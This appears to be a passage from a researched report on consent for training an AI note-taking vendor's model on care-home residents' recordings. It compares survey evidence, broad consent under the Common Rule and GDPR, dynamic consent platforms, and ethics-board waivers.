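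Asking on a form avoids the awkward conversation, but a form can be harder to refuse than a doctor. In The Markup's *The form asked my permission to share my health data* (2026), the researcher Alex Rosenblat describes checking in online for an appointment at a Virginia clinic. The privacy notice concerned a network through which providers share records, not a scribe. It listed refusal as a choice, but the page had only an "I accept" button, and Rosenblat could not continue without pressing it. Opting out required emailing another company. HHS confirmed that HIPAA neither requires patients to agree to a privacy notice nor stops providers from demanding that they do. Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, said that her own eye doctor had asked her to acknowledge a notice she never received.

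Even a fair consent form by itself is weak evidence that patients agree. In WNYC's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, Owens noted that people scroll through consent forms, leave them unread or feel pressured to agree. Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients before the visit, asking again in the room and giving them a way to change their minds. They also recommend keeping this consent separate from general treatment forms.

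### What 600 residents might answer

If the 600 care-home residents with capacity answered as the NYU patients did, about 490 would agree after a brief notice and 332, or 158 fewer, after the fuller one. Agreement varies widely across studies and with the question asked.

| Whose answers, and to what | Share | Equivalent among 600 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser patients who did not refuse after a short notice, cited by Lawrence and colleagues | More than 99.5% | More than 597 |
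| NYU patients who agreed after basic information | 81.6% | 490 |
| Stanford patients who would want the scribe again, in the survey by Shah and colleagues | 73.6% | 441 |
| NYU patients who agreed after fuller details | 55.3% | 332 |
| English fracture-clinic patients likely to opt in, in the survey by Kathiramalai and colleagues | 48.1% | 289 |
| NYU patients who did not object to sharing data with the vendor | 40.8% | 245 |

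The last row is probably closest to the vendor's request, since training depends on the vendor having the data. But none of these people were asked about quarterly fine-tuning, and there are reasons to expect the true number to be higher or lower.

Older patients may be more or less willing to agree than younger ones. Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, surveyed 1,893 patients at UC Davis before it introduced its scribe. Of these, 48% were favourable and 19% unfavourable, and people over 50 were less sceptical than the youngest adults. But the description patients read mentioned a device that listens and makes notes and did not mention an outside company, and only about a fifth of those invited completed the survey. At the English clinic, 8 of the 21 patients aged 60 or over preferred no AI, compared with none of the 15 aged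 45 to 59. These groups are very small, and neither survey was of people living in care.

Dependence on their carers would probably make care-home residents more likely to agree. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a pilot in palliative medicine, two trainee doctors asked 21 patients for consent and all 21 gave it. A resident who needs the same carer the next morning has even more reason to say yes. But the recording could make residents less likely to agree, because a care-home tool runs during washing, dressing and family visits, when the subjects that NYU patients said they would censor come up without warning.

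Other people's voices would reduce the usable recordings further. If the group used only conversations in which everyone present had agreed, and each resident independently had a 55.3% chance of agreeing, about 31% of conversations between two residents would be usable. With four residents, the figure would be about 9%, before counting carers and visitors.

### What a yes to recording covers

A resident who agrees to the tool agrees to let it record her and draft her notes. Her consent reasonably covers the vendor's processing of the audio for that purpose, if someone has told her that a vendor is involved. It may not extend far into the future. At the English clinic, 44% of patients wanted to give consent each time a clinician used the tool, and only 11% preferred to give it once for all future visits.

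A resident who agrees to be recorded for her care has not agreed to let the vendor train on the recording. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) point out in *Beyond human ears* that people who describe a health problem to a clinician may not expect a company to develop products from the conversation. American law has recognised a similar limit in at least one case, *US v Hollern*. Gerke and Simon recount that patients had signed forms allowing a chiropractor to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and was convicted under the Federal Wiretap Act. Training a note-taking model is much less abusive, so the case does not make it a crime, but it does show that permission to record for care can exclude other uses. HIPAA may allow a vendor to train on de-identified recordings, but the vendor's permission then comes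 from its contract with the care home, and it shouldn't describe the residents as having consented.

Researchers who want recordings for AI seek much fuller consent. *Longitudinal and Multimodal Recording System to Capture Real-World Patient-Clinician Conversations* describes a Mayo Clinic project, approved by an ethics board, in which patients and clinicians give written consent before any recording. Other adults in the room give verbal consent, and the team does not record if one of them declines or a child is present. Anyone taking part can stop the recording or leave the study without affecting their care, although the researchers may keep what they have already collected.

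The care-home group could at least ask residents about notes and training separately. A resident may want her carer to look at her rather than at a screen, but not want a company to learn from her voice. She should be able to have the tool write her notes and still refuse the training.

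## Could a single broad consent cover model training?

If the care-home group asks residents about training separately from note-taking, it must still choose between asking every quarter and asking once, which broad consent would allow. Researchers came to rely on broad consent for biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for studies not yet designed. Going back to every donor for each new study takes time and money, and it loses people who have moved or don't reply.

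A donor who gives broad consent agrees to research in a field described on the form, such as diabetes, whereas blanket consent permits any use. A named custodian, usually a biobank or a hospital, holds the material and is responsible for it. When a researcher later proposes a study, an ethics board or access committee checks that it fits what the donors agreed to. These safeguards make up for the missing details about future studies, since the donor relies on other people to make choices she would otherwise make herself.

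### What an American form must include

The 2018 version of the Common Rule introduced broad consent as an alternative to study-by-study consent for storing and reusing identifiable information or biological samples. The vendor's training probably falls outside the rule, but the rule is still a useful model of what a one-time consent should contain. The text is at 45 CFR 46.116(d) in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). It extends to information collected for "nonresearch purposes", which would include care-home recordings. (Maloy and Bass (2020), in *Understanding Broad Consent*, tell researchers that they cannot use it for blood left over from a check-up, but the regulation's wording contradicts them.)

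Whoever seeks the consent must describe the foreseeable risks, any benefits to the person or to others, and how far identifying records will stay confidential. They must also explain that taking part is voluntary and that people can refuse, or stop later, without losing anything they are entitled to. The form must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover the studies that follow. It must also describe the information involved, whether it may be shared, and what kinds of institution or researcher might use it. People must be given a contact for questions and reports of harm, and usually a warning that they may not receive results relevant to their own health.

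The form must also state how long the institution may keep the information and how long researchers may use it, and both periods "could be indefinite". Unless the institution plans to give people details of each study, it must warn them that it won't, and that they might have refused some of those studies. Where appropriate, the form must also disclose that someone may profit commercially from a person's biological samples and whether that person will share in the profit. This requirement and a notice about genome sequencing apply only to biological samples, so a care home could collect broad consent for voice recordings without mentioning money. An ethics board may not omit or alter any required element.

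In 2015, regulators proposed that broad consent for material from ordinary care cover only what already existed and what accumulated over the next ten years. They dropped the time limit after institutions objected to its complexity and to the work of tracking it, according to 2017 advice from the committee SACHRP, published by HHS.

If people have given broad consent, the Common Rule can exempt storage and later studies from full review. An ethics board instead does a limited review and must decide whether each later study falls within the scope of the consent. SACHRP advised boards to read the consent form and get the researcher's written assurance that everyone in the study had given valid consent. It suggested that boards should ideally also check that the study would not shock the people who had consented. SACHRP added in *FAQs Relating to Recommendations on Broad Consent* (2018) that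 a form adequate for storing data may not cover a study planned later.

### What happens when someone refuses

If a person refuses broad consent, an ethics board cannot later waive consent for research on that person's identifiable information. However, SACHRP advised HHS to count only an express refusal, so a board could still grant a waiver for someone who did not respond. It also thought a refusal should bind only the institutions and researchers named in the form. The rule does not stop anyone from de-identifying the person's data, or from using identifiable data for purposes other than research, such as quality improvement.

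If 268 of the 600 residents with capacity refused, as the NYU answers to the fuller explanation suggest, the vendor could use identifiable recordings only from the other 332. But it could remove the identifying details from all 600 residents' recordings and train on those, so an American vendor has little reason to ask for consent.

Some research institutions have also found broad consent impractical. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* page says its ethics board does not plan to use the option because it requires a sophisticated tracking system and researchers have other routes. The board at California State University, Monterey Bay, called the tracking "excessively burdensome" in CPHS's *Implementation EXCEPTION to the Revised Common Rule*. *Challenges and questions remain*, from BRANY, which reviews research for other institutions, calls the need to track refusals the "fatal flaw"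 and observes that institutions did not seem to be using the option. These are individual accounts, not a national count, but SACHRP had predicted the problem. An institution has to keep every yes and no, with its terms, for the person's lifetime and make them available across all its record systems.

The final rule also removed the main reason to seek broad consent. The proposal would have required consent even for research on de-identified biological samples, which would have pushed researchers towards broad consent. Universities objected strongly, and COGR and APLU, two associations of American research universities, found that 91% of the comments in their tally opposed the broad consent plan. Regulators dropped the requirement, so researchers could still use de-identified material without consent. In autumn 2025 HHS was considering further changes to the Common Rule, including wider exemptions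 for low-risk research, which could make broad consent even less useful.

American hospitals have shown more interest in looser versions of broad consent. *Broad-scale informed consent* (Chandler, Brady and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2017 survey of 61 federally funded research centres. Thirty-seven reported policy work on some form of wide consent, which could mean permission to contact patients about future studies or to use their samples or clinical data, and the other 24 reported none. The most common obstacles were technical systems and disruption to clinical work. Both would probably affect a care-home group more than a research hospital.

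### Europe's "certain areas" of research

Under the GDPR, consent must normally be specific to a purpose. Recital 33, a passage in the law's preamble, relaxes this for science by letting people consent to certain areas of research if the researchers follow recognised ethical standards. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) point out in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* that the term "broad consent" appears nowhere in the legislation. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar allowance in the law itself.

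In 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, ruled out relying on broad consent for "any kind of—unspecified—future research purposes" involving health data. Its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, adopted in April 2026, accept consent to an area of research when the purposes are not fully known, which can include explicit consent for health data. The organisation must add safeguards to compensate for the missing detail. Independent oversight is one of them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines*. The consultation ended on 25 June 2026, so the wording may still change.

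The relaxation applies only to research that is "genuinely scientific". The draft lists six factors, including a methodical approach, ethical conduct, verifiable results, and independence. A project that meets all six can be presumed to be scientific research, while any other must be justified as such. The care-home vendor would struggle to meet the verification factor if it keeps the model and its training data secret, and the independence factor if it chooses what the model learns based on its sales plans.

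The definition of scientific research is also under negotiation. The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would put one in the law for the first time, as Wyber (2026) explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* Science Europe, an association of research organisations, argues in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* of 27 November 2026 that the definition should depend on the nature and methods of the work, not on its expected contribution to innovation. That definition would be bad for a vendor whose best argument is that its product is useful.

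### Willing signatures and unhappy signatories

Richter, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use*, offered a broad consent form to 390 consecutive outpatients at a rheumatology clinic in Düsseldorf, and 292 (74.9%) signed it. One withdrew five months later. The form covered a European platform that pools health records for research, including research for drug companies and device makers. A team member explained the platform to patients in person, for up to 15 minutes each.

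The form had eight separate items. One allowed both universities and companies to use patients' data, so a patient could not accept one and refuse the other. Of the remaining 291 patients, 281 agreed to this item, ten left it blank, and nobody ticked "no". This is better evidence than a survey about a hypothetical request, because the patients were deciding about their own records. But the 281 were 72% of everyone who received the form, and the 228 who agreed to all eight items were 58%. The form barely mentioned AI. The patients had lived with their disease for a median of 12 years and attended a specialist clinic, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may be an upper bound.

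The platform also had the safeguards that broad consent depends on. Patients agreed to the collection of new data for five years, after which the clinic must ask again, although researchers may use the data for up to 30 years. A board that includes ethics and data security experts oversees access. The signatures are therefore evidence that patients accept broad consent under supervision, but we can infer little from them about how patients would respond to a company supervising itself.

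People who know these forms well were more critical in interviews. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 members and representatives of German patient organisations, mostly for chronic and rare diseases. They generally supported sharing data, and some saw it as a way of giving something back, but they objected to broad consent's long periods, lack of a stated purpose and loss of control. One representative worried that within five years AI might be able to identify people from data that seem safe today, and proposed a "revolving consent" that patients would renew every five years. Another wanted to be told which project had used the data and what came of it, in return for giving them up permanently.

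Twenty-two interviews are too few to show how common these views are. The interviewers expected the members they recruited, who trusted their organisations' own patient registries, to favour broad consent, which makes the criticism more significant. The two German studies do not conflict, because people may sign a consent form to support research while disliking its terms.

Rothstein and colleagues object to broad consent that gives researchers open-ended access to future health records. They imagine a healthy 25-year-old who gives a blood sample to a biobank and agrees to such access. Years later the records include mental illness, drug use or domestic violence. The patient might now refuse, but nobody asks. Few people remember a form they signed a decade ago, and the right to withdraw is little help to someone who has forgotten consenting. Rothstein and colleagues propose changing HIPAA's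 privacy rule to limit access to future identifiable records to a set period, such as five years. Researchers may reply that they would lose track of some people and that others would decline to renew. Rothstein and colleagues answer that researchers could still use data already collected from people they cannot find, and that they do not think inconvenience overrides the right to withdraw.

Their objection applies more strongly to the care homes, where a resident's condition may change within months. In January she may be telling carers about her arthritis, and by October she may be confused and calling for a husband who died years ago. A five-year limit would still allow 20 rounds of training. The vendor wants residents' conversations, whereas UK Biobank, whose participants give access to their records without a time limit, collects only coded health data and not letters or notes of conversations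 with doctors.

### Filling in the form for the care homes

The vendor could complete the American form honestly. The table lists each element of the form and what the vendor could truthfully tell a resident about quarterly training of its shared model.

| Element | What the vendor could truthfully tell a resident |
|---|---|
| Risks and benefits | The model might reproduce fragments of what you said. Better notes may help you, and will help our other customers. |
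| Confidentiality | We will restrict who hears the recordings. All our customers will use the model. |
| Right to refuse or stop | We will leave your recordings out of later rounds. Earlier rounds have already changed the model. |
| Types of research | Improving our products, including ones we have not thought of. |
| Information and users | Our engineers will use audio, transcripts and notes from your home, including talk with visitors. |
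| Duration | We will delete the recordings on a set date. We may keep the model indefinitely. |
| Notice of specific studies | We will train every quarter and will not contact you each time. |
| Results about your health | You will not receive any. |
| Contact | You can call the care home or our privacy office. |
| Commercial profit | We do not have to mention it, because a recording is not a biological sample. |

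Most of these answers would meet the requirement, although a resident who read them might well refuse. The description of the research is the clearest failure. "Improving our products" excludes nothing, because the vendor decides what its products are, whereas "diabetes research" rules out most scientific uses of a blood sample. A model tuned on care-home speech could later help to screen telephone callers for dementia or run an insurer's helpline. A reasonable person signing a form about care notes would not expect either use.

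A vendor would also be a less independent custodian than a biobank. A biobank holds donors' samples and can turn down researchers who apply to use them. The vendor would hold the recordings and be the only applicant, so it would be approving its own requests. Consent would also be harder to track, because a recording of a dining room may contain a dozen voices, while a tube of blood comes from one donor.

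Reuse by other customers cannot by itself rule out broad consent, because biobank research also spreads beyond anyone's control. A drug company can use a finding from donated samples to develop a medicine and sell it worldwide without going back to the donors. But a committee had the chance to examine the study behind the medicine before it began. A published finding about thousands of people also rarely contains anything one of them said, whereas a model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training data.

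Review of later studies would be the hardest safeguard to replace. In a biobank, researchers propose each new study with a question, a team and an end date. The vendor's quarterly training rounds repeat the same process on newer recordings, so a board that decided in January that the consent covered training would have no reason to decide differently in April unless the vendor reported a change. When a hospital in another state starts using the finished model, it isn't using the residents' recordings, so no board receives an application.

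Withdrawal also has less effect when training is not divided into separate studies. SACHRP advised that a person's withdrawal should not stop a study that has already begun using their data. If the vendor described its whole training programme as one continuing study, it could argue that a resident who withdrew in February had no right to keep her existing recordings out of the April round.

### Asking for less

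A vendor could meet several of these objections with a narrower consent form. It might ask only for permission to improve transcription for care notes, using recordings from the next two years, with an outside committee approving each round of training. The Düsseldorf platform already combines separate choices, renewal and an access board, so this approach can work, at least in a university hospital.

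The narrower purpose would give residents something definite to accept or refuse if the vendor also promised in its contract to use the resulting model only for care notes. Without that promise, the limit would apply to the recordings but not to the model trained on them. Before each round, the committee would need a short account of which recordings the vendor planned to use, what the model would learn to do and who would receive it. The committee could then stop a round, which would be harder for a board that had approved the programme only once. The two-year limit would cover eight rounds and give residents a chance to reconsider, as Rothstein and colleagues want. In Europe, the form would come much closer to the "certain area" of research that the EDPB accepts, although the vendor would still have to show that it was doing research.

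The vendor could no longer put everything it learns into one model for hospitals, clinics and care homes. It would have to maintain a separate model for care notes or ask every group of patients for a wider permission. Some companies would refuse, since the shared model is much of the reason they want the data.

Even a narrow form would cover only people who can sign it or have someone authorised to sign for them, and by the end of the two years some of the 600 would have lost the capacity to renew. UK Biobank asks participants in advance to allow use of their information "even after my incapacity or death". The care homes could ask the 600 the same question now, as a separate choice, and a resident who wanted her permission to end if she lost capacity could say so while she was still able to.

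## Could dynamic consent keep people in control?

Under dynamic consent, residents would hear about each round and could change their answers between rounds, whereas under the two-year form nobody would ask them again until the form expired.

In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) gave the standard account of the idea after EnCoRe, a project that developed it with three Oxford biobanks between 2008 and 2012. They proposed a "personalised, communication interface", in practice a website or app, where participants see how researchers use their data and change what they allow. Participants could give broad consent and ask to hear nothing more, or ask to decide on every study, and could switch later. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, use the term more narrowly, for a rule that researchers must seek agreement to each new study. They distinguish that rule from the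 software, and the care homes could adopt the software without the rule.

### How a platform works

A resident would have to prove her identity so the vendor could link her choices to her recordings. *Implementing electronic informed consent in rare disease genomics* describes a Swedish pilot that used BankID, a digital ID. For people who did not use a digital ID, staff entered paper consents into the same database. After logging in, the resident would see a list of uses, such as training the shared model or joining a university study, and could accept or refuse each.

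RUDY, a British study of rare diseases of the bones, joints and blood vessels, puts a short explanation beside each choice. When the researchers add a use, participants get an email, and the new option stays at "no" until they select it (Teare, Hogg and colleagues, 2017, *The RUDY study*). Within two weeks, the team obtained fresh consent for a plan to include relatives, which it estimated could have taken about six months with letters and signed forms. RUDY also logs every login and every time someone opens an individual record (Javaid, Forestier-Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *The RUDY study platform*).

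These features do not restrain an outside company that already has a copy of the data. Kaye and colleagues' solution was a "sticky policy", a machine-readable rule that the holder encrypts together with the data, so that anyone who receives a copy also receives the limits on its use. EnCoRe designed its prototype for biobanks, but *Patient Perspectives on Sharing Anonymized Personal Health Data Using a Digital System* proposes the same design for electronic patient records, which are closer to care-home notes.

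Few health systems could apply such rules today. In *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*, Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) divide the work into recording a choice, checking each data request against it, and enforcing the result where the data are used. They reviewed European law and infrastructure and found that many health systems still keep consent as PDF forms or free text, which software cannot readily apply.

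### What people did with the platforms

RUDY is one of several working platforms with published figures. CHRIS, a long-term health study in a rural district of northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports on its first decade. Australian Genomics built a platform called CTRL and tested it in a study of inherited heart disease, and *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) describes that test. Australian Genomics then adapted CTRL for a national project that screened couples for the risk of having a child with a severe genetic condition. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) reports what those couples chose.

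| Platform and period | People who made choices | People who later changed one |
|---|---|---|
| RUDY, June 2014 to March 2016 | 380 (one withdrew) | 2 (0.5%) |
| CHRIS, 2011 to 2018 | 13,393 | 22 (0.2%) |
| CTRL in the heart study, March 2020 to July 2022 | 91 of the 600 in the study | 0 |
| CTRL in the screening project, November 2019 onwards | 4,081 of 17,994 portal users | 272 (6.7%) |

People rarely changed their choices, but this may not mean that they were content. Among the heart patients, 78% logged in only once, and when the team emailed 50 of them to say that researchers had received their data, none logged in again. In the screening project, 61% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer, so many people were probably still finishing the form. Later changes clustered around events, with 42 people changing their answers in the week after they received their test results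 and 43 doing so after an email warned them that the portal would close and their choices would become final. A notice with a deadline seems to make some people reconsider, which is a reason to send one before each training round.

The screening project also shows how much depends on the default. Portal users had to open an optional page to make detailed choices, and 77% made none, mostly because they never opened it. They had already given broad consent on another page, so their data remained available. When the same questions were a step in enrolment, 75 of 86 people answered them, as did all 132 people who enrolled with a staff member beside them. Haas and colleagues concluded that the majority who made no detailed choices did not necessarily actively prefer broad consent.

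In the whole screening group, 23.5% made detailed choices, and 33.7% of those allowed commercial use. If the 600 residents with capacity did the same, about 48 would say yes to the vendor. The vendor could use only their recordings if silence counted as refusal, but could use the recordings of about 507 residents if silence counted as agreement. The Australians were mostly in their thirties and were deciding about DNA, so the exact numbers would differ in a care home, but whoever sets the default would still decide whether the vendor could use most of the recordings.

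Asking about universities and companies separately also reveals objections that a combined question can hide, as the Düsseldorf form's single item may have done. When the Australian couples answered separate questions, 78.2% allowed universities to use their data and 33.7% allowed companies. More of the heart patients, 45.1%, were willing to share with companies. More than half of each Australian group wanted notice every time someone shared their data.

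All these people had already joined a research project, and RUDY's researchers describe their participants as "a uniquely motivated group". They were also mostly younger than care-home residents. The heart patients who registered for CTRL did not differ in age or education from those who didn't register, but their median age was about 42, so this is weak evidence about people in their eighties. In CHRIS, older participants found the platform harder to use.

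### A trial with cardiac patients

Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, tested detailed consent choices with people closer to the residents' age. After a workshop with five experts, they built two versions of a smartphone consent screen. One put all the recipients and purposes on a single page. The other led users through several pages and let them match each kind of data to a particular recipient. Seven patients with cardiovascular disease, aged 55 to 74, tried both versions in varying order, then rated them and gave interviews.

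The researchers found no significant difference between the single page and the longer version in usability, workload, sense of control or willingness to share. Sense of control was slightly higher with the single page (5.62 out of 7 against 4.86), yet most patients said they preferred the longer version. They wanted fine control with little effort, which the researchers call the "control-burden paradox". Patients dealt with this by taking a shortcut for doctors and researchers, whom they trusted more, and asking for detailed choices for insurers and policymakers. Several wanted clear controls over AI at the start of the process, and one felt "powerless" against it.

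Seven people are too few to show that the longer version is no more tiring. All had tracked their own health for more than a year, and they tried a prototype once. The interviews are more useful because they suggest that a resident might spend time on a request from an unfamiliar company but accept one from her doctor without reading it.

### Two thousand four hundred requests

Asking 600 residents for consent to four training rounds a year would mean 2,400 requests. The heart patients' first session on CTRL lasted eight to ten minutes on average. At ten minutes each, the requests would take 400 hours a year, or ten 40-hour weeks. Most of that would be staff time if residents needed someone to hold the tablet and read the screen aloud.

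Critics of dynamic consent worry that people who receive too many requests stop reading them. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* compares the likely result to the way people click through privacy terms on websites. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, add that people who click without reading are in effect giving the blanket consent that the system was supposed to replace. Haas and colleagues saw no fatigue among the heart patients, but they had sent most of them no more than one notice, so their results can't be used to predict the effect of a request every quarter. Four requests a year is not many, but the vendor's would be nearly identical, and the makers of the fall monitor and the medication system might send their own.

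Kaye and colleagues reply that people can choose how often to hear from researchers, including never. *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research* proposes a compromise in which people give one broad consent, get an email about each use and can opt out of that use with one click. Bruns and Winkler defend something similar, arguing that people can learn about every study without approving each one. This arrangement would cut the 2,400 decisions to 600, but it relies on people reading the notices. A resident who does not use email might see none of her four notices a year, and the vendor would still count her as agreeing.

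Some residents could not use the platform alone. *Implementation process of community-based lifestyle interventions supported by technology for elderly population* describes a European project on lifestyle apps in which older people often relied on relatives to install the software, and some gave up when that help ended. CHRIS lets participants change their choices by telephone and offers help at the study centre. Kaye and colleagues suggest that a carer or relative could operate the device.

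Help with the device did not seem to push the Australian couples towards yes. Those who enrolled with staff beside them gave 69.3% yes answers, against 65.8% overall, and were less often unsure. But the couples did not depend on those staff for daily care, as residents do on their carers. The care-home group could instead bring in a helper from outside the home, such as a volunteer from an advocacy charity. Whoever helps should log in under their own name and record how the resident answered. If a daughter uses her mother's password, the log will show only that the mother agreed. (A relative who decides for a resident without capacity is in a different legal position from one who presses the buttons.)

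Even with good help, a resident might not be the right person to judge a training round. Sheehan and colleagues argue that authority over such decisions belongs with researchers and the bodies that oversee them, and that people can freely delegate choices, much as a diner asks a friend to order for them. This is a good argument for broad consent in a well-run biobank, but it does not support broad consent for a vendor that would be approving its own requests. Dynamic consent alone would not solve that problem, since the resident would be the only check on the company and could not inspect its data or plans. In RUDY, a committee that includes patients reviews each application for data, and participants make their choices within the limits it sets.

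Dynamic consent could add to the bias that comes from training only on people who can agree, because the residents able to use the platform would probably be healthier and more articulate. The Swedish pilot suggested that about 30% of adults would accept after an invitation letter. The care homes could raise participation by offering paper forms and patiently helping residents, but they should not treat silence as agreement.

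### Making a changed choice take effect

Suppose a resident changes her answer to "no" on 28 March and the next round starts on 1 April. For her choice to count, the vendor has to find her recordings, remove them from the training set and stop its subcontractors from using their copies, all within four days.

To find the recordings, the vendor needs a provenance label on each one that gives the home, the date, a code for each speaker and the uses each speaker allows. The software must copy the label to everything made from the recording, including the transcript, the draft note, the carer's corrections and any short extract in a training set. If several people speak, the vendor should follow the strictest choice among them. Most of this is ordinary database work if the vendor plans for it from the start, but it is very hard to add once the vendor has mixed the recordings of many homes.

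De-identification can break the connection between a person's choices and their data. In RUDY, a changed choice stops further use of a person's data, except for data that researchers have already anonymised. The vendor could avoid this by keeping a random code on each record, while the care home holds the only list that matches codes to residents. Such coded data remain personal data under European law, as Phuyal and colleagues point out, so a resident who consented could still withdraw.

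Each round also needs a published cut-off date. Sheehan and colleagues warn that a choice may take effect later than people expect. If the vendor fixed its list on 25 March and did not check it again, it would train on the resident's recordings four days after she refused. The vendor should therefore tell residents the cut-off date, build the training set from the choices in force that day, and check the set against residents' current choices just before training starts. Removing a recording at that stage is much easier than removing its influence from a finished model.

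The vendor may also have sent copies to a transcription company, a cloud host or people who label data. Phuyal and colleagues found that the GDPR does not specify how a withdrawal should reach these recipients. The vendor's contracts would therefore have to require each subcontractor to accept a list of blocked codes and confirm that it had applied them before the round could begin. Afterwards, the vendor should be able to tell any resident which rounds used her recordings.

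### Who could use it

Phuyal and colleagues think dynamic consent works best where people manage or contribute their own data. Among care tools, that describes an app into which a home-care client dictates her symptoms, or an AI scribe at a clinic whose patients already use an online portal. Each recording belongs mainly to one person, who has an account and can read a notice when she chooses. An always-on microphone in a dining room is a poor fit, because one person changing their consent can affect a dozen people's conversation, and nobody there has logged in.

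The care-home group could still use a slower version of dynamic consent for recordings made in residents' own rooms. Someone independent of the home would talk to each of the 600 residents once a year and record a choice about training, with "no" as the default. A yes would lapse after 12 months unless the resident renewed it. Before each round, she would get a notice in a form she could use, on paper or read aloud. At 20 minutes each, these conversations would take 200 hours a year, half as long as the quarterly requests.

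The yearly conversation should also cover what happens to the resident's data if they lose capacity. CHRIS asks every participant about this, and 86.5% said that researchers could keep using their data within the limits of their consent. Another 8.7% wanted their data anonymised and 4.9% wanted them destroyed. If the residents answered in the same proportions, about 81 of the 600 would want the vendor to anonymise or destroy their data.

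## Could an ethics board waive consent for a vendor?

Broad consent and dynamic consent both depend on people answering, so neither covers the 400 residents who lack capacity, and both lose people who never reply. By waiving consent, an ethics board could let the vendor train on everyone's recordings without asking anyone. In the United States, the vendor's product work probably falls outside the rules that require board review, so suppose that a university joins the project and the Common Rule applies.

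### What an American board must find

The Common Rule's criteria are at 45 CFR 46.116(f), and Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, in *Data Procurement and Consent*, a chapter for researchers who run trials in ordinary care, list all five. A board can waive consent only if it finds that:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the people it concerns.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
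3. If the research uses identifiable information, researchers could not practicably carry it out with information in any other form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
5. Where appropriate, people or their legal representatives will receive further relevant information afterwards.

"Minimal risk" means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or serious than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. The 2018 version of the rule added the criterion about identifiable information. In a 2026 guide, the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the FDA, still quotes the older list of four criteria and warns that people who misunderstand the criteria may apply waivers inappropriately.

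HIPAA has its own test, at 45 CFR 164.512(i), for researchers who want identifiable health information without each patient's authorisation. An ethics board or privacy board must find that the use poses no more than minimal risk to privacy. That finding requires at least an adequate plan to protect the identifiers, an adequate plan to destroy them at the earliest opportunity (unless there is a health, research or legal reason to keep them), and written assurances that, with narrow exceptions, nobody will reuse or pass on the information. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces the other two criteria, that researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver and that they could not practicably do it without the protected information. The board must also describe the information it judged necessary.

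Neither list includes a test of who benefits. A board considers benefit separately, when it decides whether to approve the study. To approve it, the board must find the risks reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce.

### The case for not asking

Some research is impossible if researchers must ask everyone. *Medical Records*, a written answer to Parliament by the British health minister Merron (2025), lists dozens of projects on heart disease and Covid that used NHS records, including one on infection, vaccination and the risk of vascular events such as clots. A rare side effect shows up only in a very large population. Writing to tens of millions of people would cost more than the study, and those who replied would differ from those who didn't, perhaps in ways that affect their risk of a clot. Almost everyone could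 benefit from the answer, and the risk to each person is small because researchers analyse coded records and have no interest in any individual.

Asking for consent can also create a risk. Williams, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Registered nurse effect on long length of stay in the heart failure*, analysed de-identified hospital records of 2,274 African American patients in Arkansas, without using AI. Their board waived consent. It agreed with the team that seeking consent would have raised the study's main risk, a loss of confidentiality, because the researchers would have needed names and contact details they otherwise never saw.

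These reasons are strong for a study that needs nearly complete data and publishes its findings. They are weaker when fewer people's records are used, when those people are easier to contact, and when fewer people benefit.

### Section 251 and the national opt-out

In England and Wales, the closest equivalent to a waiver is section 251 of the NHS Act 2006. It lets ministers make regulations that set aside the duty of confidentiality for medical purposes, if that would improve patient care or serve the public interest. The current regulations date from 2002. Researchers apply to the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG), a panel of professionals and lay members. CAG advises the Health Research Authority, which decides on research applications, while the Health Secretary decides on the rest. Applicants must show that they could not reasonably use consent or anonymous data instead, and a research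 ethics committee must also approve the research.

CAG can attach conditions and review a project every year. It reminded the applicant for a long-running study of families about its conditions after the applicant confirmed that staff ask for consent whenever participants come in for an assessment (Confidentiality Advisory Group, *Full CAG Minutes 22 September 2022*, 2022). That is a useful precedent for a care home, where staff see residents every day. CAG can also ask applicants for more evidence. To answer one request for clarification, NHS North East and North Cumbria surveyed people aged 16 to 24 about sharing their health records.

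Section 251 also usually lets people refuse, which an American waiver need not do. Since 2018, people in England have been able to stop the use of their confidential information for research and planning by registering a national data opt-out. UKHSA, the government's health protection agency, applies the opt-out when a request relies on the 2002 regulations. NHS Digital, which used to run the system, explained that the person's whole record is then removed before release. NHS England describes the service as mandatory for health and adult social care organisations. A person's last choice stays in force after death. However, the opt-out does not cover data that no longer identify anyone.

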